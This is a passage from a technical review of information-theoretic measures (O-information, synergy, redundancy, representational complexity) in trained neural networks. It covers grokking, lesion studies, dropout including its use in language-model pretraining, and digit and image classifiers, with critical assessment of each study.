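where H is entropy and the sum runs over the variables. A positive value means that redundancy dominates, and a negative value that synergy does. For three copies of one fair coin, Ω = 1 + 3(1 − 1) = 1 bit. For two fair coins and their XOR, which *Bias in O-Information Estimation* gives as an example of a maximally synergistic system, Ω = 2 + 3(1 − 2) = −1 bit. Three independent coins give 3 + 3(1 − 2) = 0.

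O-information treats all variables alike, so it includes a target only if the researcher adds the label as one of the variables. With two sources and a target, it equals R − S, which is net synergy with the sign reversed. Like net synergy, it needs no redundancy function but cannot separate redundancy from synergy.

Negative O-information can also arise without learning. In *Statistical Dark Matter*, Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2026) calculated O-information for randomly generated systems and found that synergy increasingly dominates as the number of variables grows. Fewer than one in a thousand random Gaussian systems of eight variables had a positive value. They leave open whether real systems behave the same way. A synergy-dominated layer could simply resemble a random system, so it is more informative to compare the trained network with the same network before training or with one that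 learned a different task.

The estimation method also affects how much synergy is measured. When Liardi and colleagues fitted Gaussian models to non-Gaussian data, the models consistently had less synergy than the data, and the loss grew with the number of variables. Gaussian copula estimates have a similar weakness because they describe all dependence through pairwise correlations. Two coins and their XOR have zero pairwise correlation, so these estimates would treat the three as independent.

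### Grokking on modular addition

Sometimes a network fits its training examples perfectly but keeps failing on new ones for a long time before suddenly succeeding. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*. Barak and colleagues produced it on parity tasks by limiting the number of training examples. Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, tracked synergy and redundancy during grokking.

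Their task was addition modulo 97. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 96 and gives the remainder after dividing their sum by 97. They trained five networks for each setting on 40 per cent of the 9,409 possible pairs. Each network had one hidden layer of 250 neurons, far too many to search every group, so they sorted neurons with similar activity into ten clusters. They then searched the combinations of clusters for the lowest O-information, which they report as synergy, and the highest, which they report as redundancy. The two values can come from different clusters, so they can rise together. They also rescaled each value to run from 0 to 1, so the curves show when each quantity rises and falls but not which is larger.

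The main variable was weight decay, a form of regularisation that pulls weights towards zero during training. The paper distinguishes five phases at low weight decay (it gives the value as both 0.01 and 0.1).

| Phase | Synergy | Redundancy | Performance on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature learning | Low | High | – |
| Emergence | Rises | Falls | Error peaks |
| Divergence | Falls | Falls | Small peak in error |
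| Delayed emergence | Rises | Rises | – |
| Decoupling | Falls | Rises | Accuracy rises |

With a weight decay of 2.0, synergy peaked higher and the network went straight from emergence to decoupling, so the delay before generalisation was shorter. Making the initial weights eight times larger, with no weight decay, also led directly to an emergence phase. Networks with a weight decay of 10 or 50 never generalised and had less synergy. Clauw and colleagues suggest that an early synergy peak could predict grokking, but add that this needs more models and statistical tests.

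Riedl and Rosas cite these results as partial support for their own conjecture. Drawing on the parity theory, they predict that redundancy dominates while a network memorises and that synergy abruptly takes over when it generalises. They also predict that regularisation which suppresses higher-order dependencies will delay or prevent generalisation without affecting memorisation. The early rise in synergy fits the first prediction except in its timing, because synergy falls and redundancy grows while accuracy on new examples rises. Synergy therefore looks more like a temporary stage in learning a general solution than a property of the solution itself.

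A later experiment involving one of the same researchers, Stramaglia, also associates generalisation with redundancy. In *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification*, Pomarico, Cilli and colleagues (2025) trained a tensor network, a chain of small arrays of numbers adapted from quantum physics, to sort very small images into dresses, sneakers and bags. The O-information of the three output scores started strongly negative and became positive after eight or nine training sweeps, when the classifier began to generalise. A second classifier overfitted satellite images of farmland, and its O-information stayed negative.

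Pomarico and colleagues interpret the positive value as a sign of successful learning, but this cannot be a general rule. For three equally common classes, a perfect classifier that gave the right class a score of 1 and the other two a score of 0 would produce scores with an O-information of about −0.42 bits. Their successful model also had a test accuracy below 10 per cent on bags. Because they measured output scores, the result is only weak evidence about how hidden neurons share information.

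### Retraining the most synergistic neurons

Curves that rise and fall together cannot show whether a network needs its synergistic neurons. Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia had earlier tried to find out by retraining parts of a network, in *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance* (2022). They trained 20 networks to classify handwritten digits. Each had three hidden layers of 20 neurons and reached at least 96 per cent accuracy. In each layer, they searched for the groups of neurons with the lowest and highest O-information, counting the digit's label as one of the variables.

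In trained digit classifiers, redundancy dominated the first layer and synergy dominated the last, possibly because early neurons detect features that many digits share, such as edges, while later ones specialise in particular classes. These results compare layers only after training, so they do not show that training raised synergy. In other experiments on digit classifiers, covered in a later section, training made information easier to read from single neurons.

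Clauw and colleagues then reset the most synergistic groups to their initial weights and retrained them with the remaining neurons frozen. Accuracy fell less with these groups than with random groups or groups of individually informative neurons. This is evidence that O-information can identify useful groups that a neuron-by-neuron ranking misses. But they did not compare these groups with the most redundant ones, so the advantage might come from choosing neurons as a group and not from synergy.

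The grokking study included a better control, in which the researchers retrained the synergistic neurons alone and, separately, all the others. With a weight decay of 2.0, the synergistic part generalised in fewer passes through the data than the full network. However, in the networks that went straight into the emergence phase, the difference between the two parts was "not that large". The researchers call the findings preliminary. If the neurons outside the synergistic group can learn the task nearly as well, the group is not essential for generalisation.

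None of these three researchers co-wrote the study by Proca and colleagues, so their work is independent evidence that synergy changes during training, though Marinazzo later co-wrote *Statistical Dark Matter* with Rosas and Mediano. Both Clauw studies used the Gaussian copula estimator, and neither varied the number of inputs or modalities in the task.

### Four tasks in recurrent networks

The closest test of the original claim is a conference poster by Ampuero, Díaz and Orio (2025), *Synergistic high-order statistics in a neural network is related to task complexity*. They trained each recurrent network on one of four tasks. In Go/NoGo, the network responds to one signal and withholds its response to another. Negative patterning requires a response to either of two stimuli alone but not to both together, much like XOR. The other two tasks were temporal discrimination and context-dependent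 decision-making, in which a cue determines how the network should respond.

After training, the researchers measured O-information in groups of 3 to 11 hidden neurons. Networks trained on the context-dependent task had more synergy, while those trained on the simpler Go/NoGo task had more redundancy. Removing connections after training had no visible effect on either. The estimator uses distances between neighbouring data points, so it can detect XOR relationships that the Gaussian copula misses.

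This agrees with the NeuroGym result, although the type of recurrent network and the measure are different. The abstract gives no effect sizes and reports results for only the two extreme tasks. The result for negative patterning would be especially useful, because that task requires combining both inputs without a context cue. If it produced as much synergy as the context-dependent task, combining inputs would be enough to explain the increase. The context-dependent task is also more complex in several other ways, and networks with more synergy had activity that varied along more dimensions.

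Synergy appeared mainly in small groups of neurons and redundancy in larger ones. Proca and colleagues also reported more synergy in small groups. In random systems, synergy instead becomes more dominant as the number of variables grows, so the networks' synergy is unlikely to be just what a random system would have.

Ampuero and colleagues work in Valparaíso, and none of them took part in the original study, but they knew of it. *Dynamical noise can enhance high-order statistical structure in complex systems* (2023), an earlier paper with Orio as contact author, repeats the original study's main conclusion.

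### Evolved reservoir networks

In most of these studies, researchers changed the training and measured how synergy changed. In *Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics*, Tolle, Luppi and colleagues (2026) also did the reverse, selecting networks for a quantity related to synergy and measuring their performance.

They used reservoir computers, in which a recurrent network's internal weights stay fixed and training adjusts only the readout weights that turn its activity into an output. The task was to forecast six chaotic systems, including the Lorenz attractor, a simplified model of atmospheric convection. Each reservoir had 100 neurons, connected according to a map of the links between 100 regions of the human cortex. After a short run of real data, each reservoir received its own forecasts as input for 1,000 time steps.

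The researchers compared how well the forecast V predicts its own next value with how well the neurons X₁ to X₁₀₀ predict it one at a time:

Ψ = I(Vₜ;Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ;Vₜ₊₁)

If Ψ is positive, the forecast contains information about its own future that the neurons carry only jointly. A zero or negative value is inconclusive, because the sum counts redundant information once for every neuron that carries it. If all 100 neurons carried the same tenth of a bit, for instance, the formula would subtract ten bits.

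Tolle and colleagues evolved ten populations of 100 reservoirs for 3,000 generations, keeping the settings that gave the most accurate forecasts and varying the rest. Ψ rose as the error fell. When they selected for high Ψ instead in ten more populations, the error fell as Ψ rose, apart from brief spikes. They also tested 4,000 reservoirs with random settings. In all six systems, the median probability of a successful forecast given a positive Ψ was above 0.8. In four of the systems, forecasts without a positive Ψ usually failed.

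In a 2024 preprint, Tolle and colleagues describe two further experiments on the readout. More training data reduced the error and made a positive Ψ more likely. Shuffling the trained readout weights lowered Ψ by about 3.5 standard deviations, so the high values depended on what the readout had learned and not just on having many neurons.

The formula for Ψ offers a simpler explanation for part of the link. An accurate forecast of a smooth trajectory is easy to predict from its own previous value, which raises the first term whatever the neurons do. The published paper attributes the rise in Ψ both to this term and to single neurons predicting less. The forecast is also a weighted sum of all the neurons, and Barrett's Gaussian examples show that addition alone can create synergy. The results are good evidence that accurate forecasts drew on many neurons, but not that those neurons interacted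 in a complicated way.

Selecting for Ψ comes closer to testing causation than comparing trained networks does. But according to the preprint, the study does not prove causation, because evolution may have changed some other property that affects both Ψ and accuracy. The study is also not independent of the original one, since Luppi and Mediano worked on both.

Tolle and colleagues also tested whether synergy supports general-purpose learning. They evolved reservoirs for one chaotic system and tried them on others. Selecting for a positive Ψ only sometimes gave better results on unfamiliar systems than selecting for accuracy. Reservoirs with random connections did as well as those with brain-like ones.

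### Training a network to maximise redundancy

An experiment in *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks* (Blümel, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) seems to point the other way. A Hopfield network is a recurrent network that stores patterns and can recover one from a damaged copy. With the classical learning rule, it can store about 0.14 patterns per neuron. When Blümel and colleagues instead trained each neuron to maximise redundancy, a network of 100 neurons stored 1.59 patterns per neuron, more than ten times as many. Synergy was close to zero until the network exceeded its capacity and recall failed.

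The group is separate from Proca and colleagues, and its experiment shows that the training goal affects capacity. But redundancy may not be essential, because training each neuron to maximise the plain mutual information between its output and the correct value gave about the same capacity, 1.62.

The result also does not contradict the claim that synergy grows with integration, because the sources are different. Here, the two sources are a neuron's total input from the rest of the network and the correct value for that neuron, and the target is the neuron's output. High redundancy means that the total input already provides the correct value. That input combines the activity of 99 other neurons, so information that counts as redundant here could still be synergistic among those neurons.

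## Dropout, redundancy and resistance to damage

How a network stores information depends on its training method as well as the tasks it learns. The most direct evidence concerns dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units on each training pass. Proca and colleagues found that dropout made small networks more redundant and more resistant to damage, but networks that had to combine two inputs stayed fragile.

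### How dropout works

Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, introduced dropout as a remedy for overfitting, in which a network performs well on its training examples but poorly on new ones. Training with dropout repeats three steps for every example:

1. Set the activation of each hidden unit to zero with probability p, the drop rate. Hinton and colleagues used 0.5.
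2. Run the example through the remaining units and measure the error.
3. Use the error to adjust the weights of those units, then make a fresh random choice for the next example.

After training, every unit stays on. At a drop rate of 0.5, about twice as many units are then active as during training, so Hinton and colleagues halved each unit's outgoing weights. A network of n units has 2ⁿ possible subsets of active units, and the full network's prediction approximates an average of the predictions from all these subsets.

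On a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits, the best published result for an ordinary network without extra tricks was 160 errors. Dropping half the hidden units cut this to about 130, and dropping 20 per cent of the pixels as well cut it to about 110.

Hinton and colleagues wanted to prevent *co-adaptation*, in which a unit is helpful only when several specific other units are present. Dropout often removes a unit's usual partners, so the unit has to learn something useful by itself or with whichever units remain. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, compare this to conspiracies, where ten plots of five people each are more likely to cause havoc than one plot that needs fifty people to play their parts. If each person has an even chance of turning up, at least one of the ten small groups will be complete 27 per cent of the time, while the group of fifty will be complete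 less than once in 10¹⁵ attempts.

Srivastava and colleagues also compared what single units learned in two networks trained to reproduce images of digits, one with dropout and one without. Each network had 256 hidden units, and the two had similar errors on new images. Single units responded to edges, strokes and spots in the network trained with dropout, but did not seem to detect anything meaningful in the other. This fits the idea that dropout moves information from groups into single units, though the researchers compared the units' weights by eye and did not measure information.

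### Why dropout penalises synergy

Dropout should work against synergy because it removes synergistic information more often than redundant information. If each unit is dropped independently with probability p, information available only from k units together survives a training pass with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, since all k must stay on. If k units each carry a copy, the information survives with probability 1 − pᵏ, since it is lost only when all of them are off. The table compares the two for k = 2, alongside information that only one unit carries.

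| Drop rate | Needs both of two units | Carried by one unit only | Copied in two units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The gap widens as k grows. With three units and a drop rate of 0.5, the probabilities are 0.125 for joint information and 0.875 for copies.

Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2020), in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, proved that dropout multiplies the learning signal from a k-way interaction by the same factor, (1 − p)ᵏ. Here k counts input variables if dropout applies to the inputs, and hidden units if it applies to a hidden layer. They define a pure interaction effect as the part of a function that depends on a group of variables and that no smaller group can explain, which for two binary variables is a weighted XOR. A network trained with dropout can still learn complex interactions,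 but more slowly than simple effects.

The form of the penalty depends on the scaling. According to *Don't Drop Dropout* (Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues, 2026), standard software libraries multiply the surviving activations by 1/(1 − p) during training, where p is the drop rate, and leave the weights unchanged afterwards. This restores the average product of k units, but at a drop rate of 0.5 the product on any one pass is either zero or 2ᵏ times its normal size. Larger interactions therefore have a noisier signal instead of a weaker one.

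Lengerich and colleagues tested the idea on 1,500 examples, each with 25 random inputs and a random target. The data contained nothing to learn, so any effect a network found was spurious. Dropout reduced these effects, and it reduced interactions among several inputs more than effects of single inputs.

They also added an artificial class to a dataset of newsgroup posts, which was the correct answer only when k extra random features all exceeded 0.5. The best dropout rate fell from 0.375 with one such feature to 0.25 with two and 0.125 with three. On bicycle-hire data, where demand depends on combinations of hour, day and week, the best rate was zero. So dropout has a drawback when a task depends on combinations of features.

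Two studies that measure interactions with game theory also find that dropout weakens them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) proved this for interactions between input variables in *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View*. Performance improved further when they added a training penalty on interactions, which suggests that dropout reduces overfitting partly by weakening interactions. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) analyses a version of dropout that always keeps the same number of inputs. If five of ten inputs remain, an interaction that needs more than five disappears, while smaller ones change only slightly.

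Interaction and synergy overlap, but synergy can occur without interaction. In Barrett's Gaussian example, a target that is the sum of two sources and some noise has synergy, yet each source has the same effect whatever the other's value. Dropout does not slow learning of such a sum the way it slows learning of XOR. Evidence that dropout suppresses interactions therefore only partly supports the claim that it suppresses synergy. Testing that claim fully requires measuring synergy directly in the hidden units.

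### Logic-gate networks trained with dropout

Proca and colleagues trained small networks, with two hidden layers of ten neurons, on one of two logic gates with two binary inputs. COPY repeats the first input and ignores the second, while XOR needs both. They used dropout rates of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. After each network converged, they switched dropout off and calculated pairwise redundancy and synergy as shares of the total information. The figure legend gives n = 20, which would fit a comparison of ten networks with dropout and ten without.

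Dropout significantly increased redundancy in the hidden layers in both tasks. The increase also appeared in networks with twenty neurons per layer and when redundancy was measured with the I_min function. With dropout, redundancy also grew from each layer to the next.

Dropout reduced both the redundancy and the synergy of the two inputs with respect to the first hidden layer in the COPY networks, but preserved both in the XOR networks. Proca and colleagues conclude that dropout removes information the task does not need. They suggest that an irrelevant input can disturb the answer when dropout switches off a neuron that normally cancels that input's effect.

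Redundancy and synergy fell together in the COPY networks. Under MMI, both depend on what the weaker input contributes, so both are zero if the layer stops responding to the second input. The finding is good evidence that the network learned to ignore an input, but little evidence of a preference for one kind of storage.

The increase in redundancy in the hidden layers is more informative, but redundancy is measured as a share of the total, so it can appear to rise when other information disappears. This could explain part of the increase in the COPY networks, which discarded the second input. It explains the increase in the XOR networks less well, because they kept both inputs.

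These networks also had far more capacity than their task required. Two binary inputs have only four combinations, so a layer can carry at most 2 bits about them, and the answer is 1 bit. Ten neurons can easily hold several copies of that information. In a network that has to store many more facts, each copy would take up capacity needed for other facts, so dropout might have a different effect.

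### Removing the most synergistic neurons

Proca and colleagues then removed neurons from the trained networks to find out which ones mattered. They ranked the neurons in each layer by average pairwise synergy, then set their activations to zero one after another, starting from the top or the bottom of the ranking, and measured performance as they went. They did not retrain the networks afterwards. The tests covered networks trained without dropout and networks trained with a drop rate of 0.5.

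Removing the most synergistic neurons did more harm than removing the least synergistic, especially in the XOR networks. Dropout helped the COPY networks most. They worked until more than half of their neurons were gone, even when the most synergistic were removed first. The XOR networks still failed quickly when they lost their synergistic neurons, although they tolerated the loss of the others much better.

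Dropout protects the two tasks unequally, perhaps because XOR needs more kinds of hidden unit than COPY. COPY needs only one kind, which repeats the first input. If all ten neurons in a layer do this, dropout at a rate of 0.5 removes all of them about once in 1,000 passes. A simple XOR network needs two kinds, one active when only the first input is 1 and the other when only the second is. With five neurons of each kind, dropout removes all of at least one kind on about 6 per cent of passes, some sixty times as often.

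Training with dropout also prepared the networks for this kind of damage. At a drop rate of 0.5, dropout sets about half of the neurons in each layer to zero on every training pass, and the lesions set neurons to zero in the same way. A COPY network that survives the loss of half its neurons is therefore working under conditions similar to those it was trained in. It may be less robust to other damage, such as small errors in its weights.

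Proca and colleagues give three possible reasons why synergistic neurons matter more, and they point out that all three could be true:

- Synergistic neurons may carry more information together than other neurons carry individually.
- The task may need this particular information in order to integrate its inputs.
- The information may be more fragile, because disturbing one neuron can corrupt what a whole group carries.

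The experiment cannot separate these explanations because setting a neuron to zero removes its information, interrupts any integration it takes part in and disturbs its partners, all at once. The larger effect in the XOR networks gives some support to the second explanation, since only XOR requires integration, but those networks may also have had fewer spare copies or more information in their synergistic groups.

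A simpler explanation is that the ranking partly separates working neurons from idle ones. The networks used rectified linear units, which output zero whenever their total input is negative, and some of these units can end up at zero for every input. Such a neuron carries no information, so its synergy with every partner is zero, it ranks at the bottom, and removing it does no harm. A neuron that duplicates another also tends to score low, and removing it does little harm because the other neuron still carries the same information.

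A better control would compare neurons that individually carry equal amounts of information but differ in synergy. If the more synergistic neurons still mattered more, that would weaken both the first explanation and the idle-neuron explanation. Adding slight noise to neurons instead of removing them would help test the third explanation, because fragile information should degrade first. A later section covers more recent lesion experiments on the attention heads of language models.

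### Robustness without copies

Proca and colleagues describe a trade-off in which redundancy makes a network robust but uses its neurons inefficiently, while synergy uses them efficiently but leaves the network vulnerable to damage. Their results support this for small networks, but it is too strict as a general rule.

Srivastava and colleagues had instead expected units in the same layer to keep learning different things. They wrote that making many copies of each hidden unit would be a poor defence against dropout, for the same reason that repeating a message is a poor way to send it over a noisy line. Engineers protect messages more efficiently by adding a few check digits that depend on several parts of the message.

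A layer of neurons could protect two bits against the loss of any one unit without duplicating either bit. Suppose three units carry A, B and the XOR of A and B, where A and B are independent fair bits. If any one unit fails, the other two still determine both bits, provided that the next layer can tell which unit is missing. Copying each bit would take four units.

A network can have high pairwise synergy and still tolerate the loss of a unit, as this example shows. Each unit carries 1 bit about the pair (A, B), and any two units carry both bits, so under MMI every pair of units has 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. Half of the information in each pair of units is synergistic, yet the layer can lose any single unit without losing information about (A, B). Full-order synergy, which measures the smallest loss from removing any one unit, is zero here and correctly reflects this robustness.

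Networks as small as those in the logic-gate experiment would gain little from such codes, because they have only one or two bits to protect and plenty of neurons to hold copies. Wider networks that have more information to store might benefit more.

### A test in larger image networks

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, examined the effect of dropout at a more realistic scale, using ResNet50, an image classifier whose second-to-last layer has 2,048 neurons. They trained simple linear classifiers on random subsets of that layer and measured what fraction of the neurons they could discard while keeping 90 per cent of the full layer's accuracy.

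Researchers could discard 90 per cent of the neurons on a dataset with ten kinds of object, but only 20 per cent on one with 102 kinds of flower. How redundant a layer looks therefore depends on what the classifier has to extract from it.

Nanda and colleagues then trained versions with dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.8. The rate made almost no difference to redundancy, although they had expected more at higher rates. A penalty on correlated activity between neurons also had little effect. The width of the layer mattered much more. When they retrained the network with only eight neurons in that layer, nearly all eight were necessary. Nanda and colleagues suggest that this kind of redundancy may be inevitable once a layer is wide enough.

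This result limits how far the logic-gate finding extends but does not directly contradict it, because the two studies measure different things. In PID, information is redundant when single neurons each carry it. Nanda and colleagues call a layer redundant if many large subsets of its neurons work equally well, even if no single neuron in them is informative. They found that a random subset of more than about 20 per cent of the layer did about as well as the same number of principal components, the directions in which the layer's activity varies most. Each neuron could therefore carry a different mixture of a limited number of signals, so that information could be synergistic within a small group and still be available from many different groups.

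They also trained a new classifier for every subset, whereas Proca and colleagues left the damaged network as it was. Dropout could make the original network more tolerant of missing neurons without changing how much a retrained classifier can recover.

### Weight decay, early stopping and noise

Other forms of regularisation do not necessarily have the same effect as dropout. Weight decay penalises large weights, regardless of how many units have to be present together. In Lengerich and colleagues' experiments on data with nothing to learn, strong weight decay reduced interactions only modestly. Weight decay strong enough to match dropout made training unstable, and at values above 0.2 the networks gave the same output for every input.

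In the grokking study by Clauw and colleagues, raising the weight decay to 2.0 led to a higher peak in synergy. They suggest that stronger weight decay either encourages the network to share features or makes it easier for training to find ways of combining them. The result shows that regularisation in general cannot be equated with more redundancy, though it is not the exact opposite of the dropout finding, because they used a different measure and tracked a temporary peak.

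Lengerich and colleagues found that early stopping, which ends training before a network starts to overfit, works well alongside dropout, although it does not specifically target interactions. Networks tend to learn simple functions before complex ones, and dropout delays the complex ones further, so stopping early leaves fewer complex functions in the network.

Noise should favour copies for the same reason that dropout does. Srivastava and colleagues describe dropout as a way of adding noise to hidden units. If each of three binary units has a 10 per cent chance of flipping, a majority vote among three copies of a bit is right 97 per cent of the time. The parity of the three units, which depends on all of them, is right only 76 per cent of the time. Proca and colleagues did not train networks with any noise other than dropout, so it remains a prediction that other kinds of noise favour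 copies in hidden units.

The closest evidence comes from adversarial training, in which a network learns from images with small changes designed to make it fail. Nanda and colleagues found much more redundancy in a ResNet50 trained this way than in the standard version. Two random subsets of 10 per cent of its neurons were about as similar to each other as two subsets of 20 per cent in the standard network. These changes are deliberate and affect the input, unlike random noise in the hidden layers. Still, the kind of disturbance used in training seems to matter more here than the drop rate.

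### Dropout in large language models

Developers of large language models have mostly stopped using dropout in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which models learn to predict text. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) traces the decline from the original dropout rate of 0.5 to 0.1 in the early language models BERT, GPT-2 and T5. The developers of the later open LLaMA models do not report using it. Elhoushi and colleagues add that PaLM, a large Google model from 2022, used dropout only in fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows. These examples come from published training recipes, and the leading companies no longer disclose most details of theirs.

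Large language models are often pretrained without dropout, mainly because dropout was a remedy for overfitting. A large model usually sees each piece of its pretraining text only once, so it has little opportunity to memorise the text. Dropout can still help when data is scarce and a model has to train on it several times.

Liu and colleagues pretrained BERT and two Pythia models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, with and without dropout to test whether it is harmful or just unnecessary. Without dropout, the models predicted text better, the Pythia models scored higher on a grammar test, and BERT scored higher on question answering after fine-tuning. Using dropout only for the first 35 per cent of training was also worse than using none.

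Liu and colleagues tested redundancy indirectly by trying to change individual facts stored in the BERT models with two editing methods. Edits with MEND, which changes the weights, succeeded more often in the model trained without dropout. ReFT, which changes the activations, showed no significant difference. They suggest that dropout makes a model store several independent copies of a fact, so an edit can miss some of them. This agrees with the logic-gate result, but they did not locate or count any copies, and only one of the two methods showed the effect.

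One form of dropout that may return is *layer dropout*, which skips whole layers at random during training. Elhoushi and colleagues argue for it based on more than 2,400 training experiments on models with 271 million to 8.2 billion parameters. In early comparisons at a drop rate of 0.1, it made text prediction about 3 per cent worse. With better settings, including more dropout in later layers and less as training went on, it reduced training computation by up to 25 per cent with similar or better results. Models trained at higher dropout rates performed better when the researchers skipped layers after training.

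Layer dropout should affect synergy differently from ordinary dropout. All the neurons in a skipped layer disappear together, so if a layer is skipped with probability p, information that needs k of its neurons survives with probability 1 − p, however large k is. Copies within the layer offer no extra protection. Layer dropout discourages information that depends on several layers at once, and a model can become robust to missing layers without its neurons becoming less synergistic.

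The dropout result does not carry over directly to current language models, because most of them were trained without the dropout that made the logic-gate networks redundant. They may still store information redundantly, since ResNet50 showed plenty of redundancy at every drop rate. Researchers would have to measure a large model itself to learn how it divides information between single units and groups.

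## The case that training makes information readable from single neurons

The opposing argument is that a network's layers can make information easier for later layers to read but can't add any. An image of a handwritten 7 already contains all the information any layer will have about which digit it is, because processing a signal never increases the information it carries about something else. In the image, the digit depends on relations among hundreds of pixels, and a single pixel carries very little information about it. In the output layer, each digit has its own unit. Somewhere in between, information that was available only from combinations has to become available from single units. On this view, dependence on combinations should fall from layer to layer. It should also fall during training, because an untrained network mixes its inputs at random.

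The way a network produces its answer supports the argument. An output unit scores its digit by adding up weighted activations from the last hidden layer, and a weighted sum of two binary units cannot compute their XOR, so earlier layers have to resolve relations like XOR. However, a weighted sum can draw on many units at once, and Barrett's Gaussian example showed that adding sources together is enough to produce synergy. The last hidden layer should therefore be easy to read, but single neurons need not carry the answer. To find out whether they do, researchers need to measure how many neurons it takes to identify the digit.

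### Representational complexity

Ehrlich and colleagues built such a measure from a PID in which every neuron in a layer is a source and the correct label is the target. Each term of the decomposition corresponds to information that can be obtained from any one of several groups of neurons, and the *degree of synergy*, m, is the size of the smallest group. If a piece of information is available from neuron 1, from neuron 4, or from neurons 2 and 3 together, m is 1. If it is available only from neurons 1 and 2 together or from neurons 3, 4 and 5 together, m is 2.

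*Representational complexity*, C, is the average degree of synergy, with each term weighted by the information it contains:

C = Σ Π(α) m(α) / I(S;Y)

Here α runs over the terms, Π(α) is the information in each term, and I(S;Y) is the information the whole layer carries about the label. If C is 1, every piece of information is available from some single neuron. If C equals the number of neurons, a reader learns nothing about the label without reading the entire layer.

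The terms depend on a redundancy function, and Ehrlich and colleagues use one called *shared exclusions*. It counts information as redundant to the extent that the sources rule out the same possibilities. Suppose two binary neurons encode four equally likely labels as 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the correct label is 00. The first neuron rules out 10 and 11, and the second rules out 01 and 11, so both rule out 11. Excluding one label of the four raises the probability of the correct one from 1/4 to 1/3, a gain of log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits. This is the redundancy. Each neuron carries 1 bit in total, which leaves 0.585 bits of unique information in each and 0.415 bits of synergy:

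C = [(0.415 + 0.585 + 0.585) × 1 + 0.415 × 2] / 2 = 1.21

The table gives the values that Ehrlich and colleagues report for six simple codes.

| Code | C |
|---|---|
| 4 labels, one neuron for each (a one-hot code) | 1 |
| 4 labels as two binary digits, each copied in two neurons | 1.21 |
| 16 labels in four binary neurons | 1.67 |
| 16 labels, one neuron for each | 1 |
| XOR of two neurons with eight levels each | 1.89 |
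| Parity of three neurons with eight levels each | 2.83 |

In the XOR and parity codes, where each neuron counts as either high or low, even a single bit can depend almost entirely on a combination of neurons. Ehrlich and colleagues conclude from the other codes that a layer has to store more information in combinations as it approaches its full capacity.

That conclusion depends partly on the redundancy function. When four binary neurons encode 16 labels, each neuron carries one independent bit. A function that assigns zero redundancy to independent neurons would give this code a complexity of 1, not 1.67.

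A code can also have a complexity of 1 when different neurons identify different labels. In the one-hot code for four labels, each label activates a different neuron, so the active neuron identifies the label. Any one neuron provides only 0.811 of the 2 bits on average. MMI uses these averages and would give the same code a complexity of about 1.84.

Shared exclusions can produce negative redundancy. If both inputs to a binary XOR gate are 0, the output is 0, and each input alone rules out the case in which both are 1. The output would also have been 0 in that case, so excluding it lowers the probability of the correct answer from 1/2 to 1/3. The function counts this as −0.585 bits of redundancy, which leaves XOR with 0.415 bits of synergy and a complexity of 1.42. The effect almost disappears with eight levels per neuron, which is why the value in the table is close to 2. For a trained network,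 whether C rises or falls is therefore more informative than its exact value.

### Digit and image classifiers

Ehrlich and colleagues trained 20 networks to classify handwritten digits. Each network narrowed from 784 pixels to three successive layers of five neurons, with eight activation levels per neuron. The networks correctly classified 99.9 per cent of the training images and 95.1 per cent of new ones. Complexity, measured on the training images, fell in all three layers during training and was lower in each successive layer.

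The output layer in these networks was one-hot, with a complexity of exactly 1, so the hidden layers might have been adapting to the output format. To check, the researchers trained networks to output the digit as a four-bit binary number. For ten equally frequent digits, that code has a complexity of 1.46. Complexity in the hidden layers rose briefly after about ten passes through the data, then fell below 1.46. The hidden layers had become easier to read than the output, which is good evidence that the trend does not depend on a one-hot output.

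The trend also appeared in a larger network trained on CIFAR10, which contains small photographs in ten classes. Its last two hidden layers had five neurons each. Over ten runs, complexity stayed level or rose slightly for about ten passes, then fell close to 1. It was again lower in the later layer. These networks classified 99.9 per cent of the training images correctly but only 68.9 per cent of new ones, so the measurement partly describes how they encoded images they had memorised. In the digit networks, complexity late in training was consistently higher on new images than on training images.

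A further experiment forced networks to memorise by assigning the digit labels at random. Complexity peaked at around 200 passes, as accuracy on the training images began to rise, and complexity measured on those images then fell. This resembles the peak in synergy that Clauw and colleagues found during grokking, though these networks had no general rule to discover and reached only 30 per cent accuracy.

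Complexity stayed high after the peak on new images with random labels. This result is hard to interpret because those images had no real relation to their labels. Five neurons with eight levels each have 32,768 joint states, and the test set had 60,000 images, so some joint states would look informative by chance. The same effect may inflate complexity early in ordinary training, when a layer carries little real information about the label.

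### Sampling neurons and grouping them

Proca and colleagues measured synergy in pairs of neurons. Ehrlich and colleagues reject this method because a sample of neurons can make a layer look simpler or more complex than it is. This could distort a comparison between early and late training. Suppose a layer first holds a bit in the parity of three neurons and later in the parity of two. Complexity falls from about 3 to about 2, but pairwise synergy rises from zero because no pair carried the bit before.

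Ehrlich and colleagues found the highest complexity early in training, which suggests that measuring only pairs of neurons misses the most information at that stage. They also drew five neurons at random from a layer of ten. Complexity in these samples fell during training, but it varied much more than in the five-neuron layers.

They prefer *coarse-graining*, which combines neurons into groups and treats each group as one source, so that no neuron is left out. Information that requires m groups of d neurons each must require at least m neurons and at most d × m. The true complexity therefore has limits on both sides:

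C(groups) ≤ C(neurons) ≤ d × C(groups)

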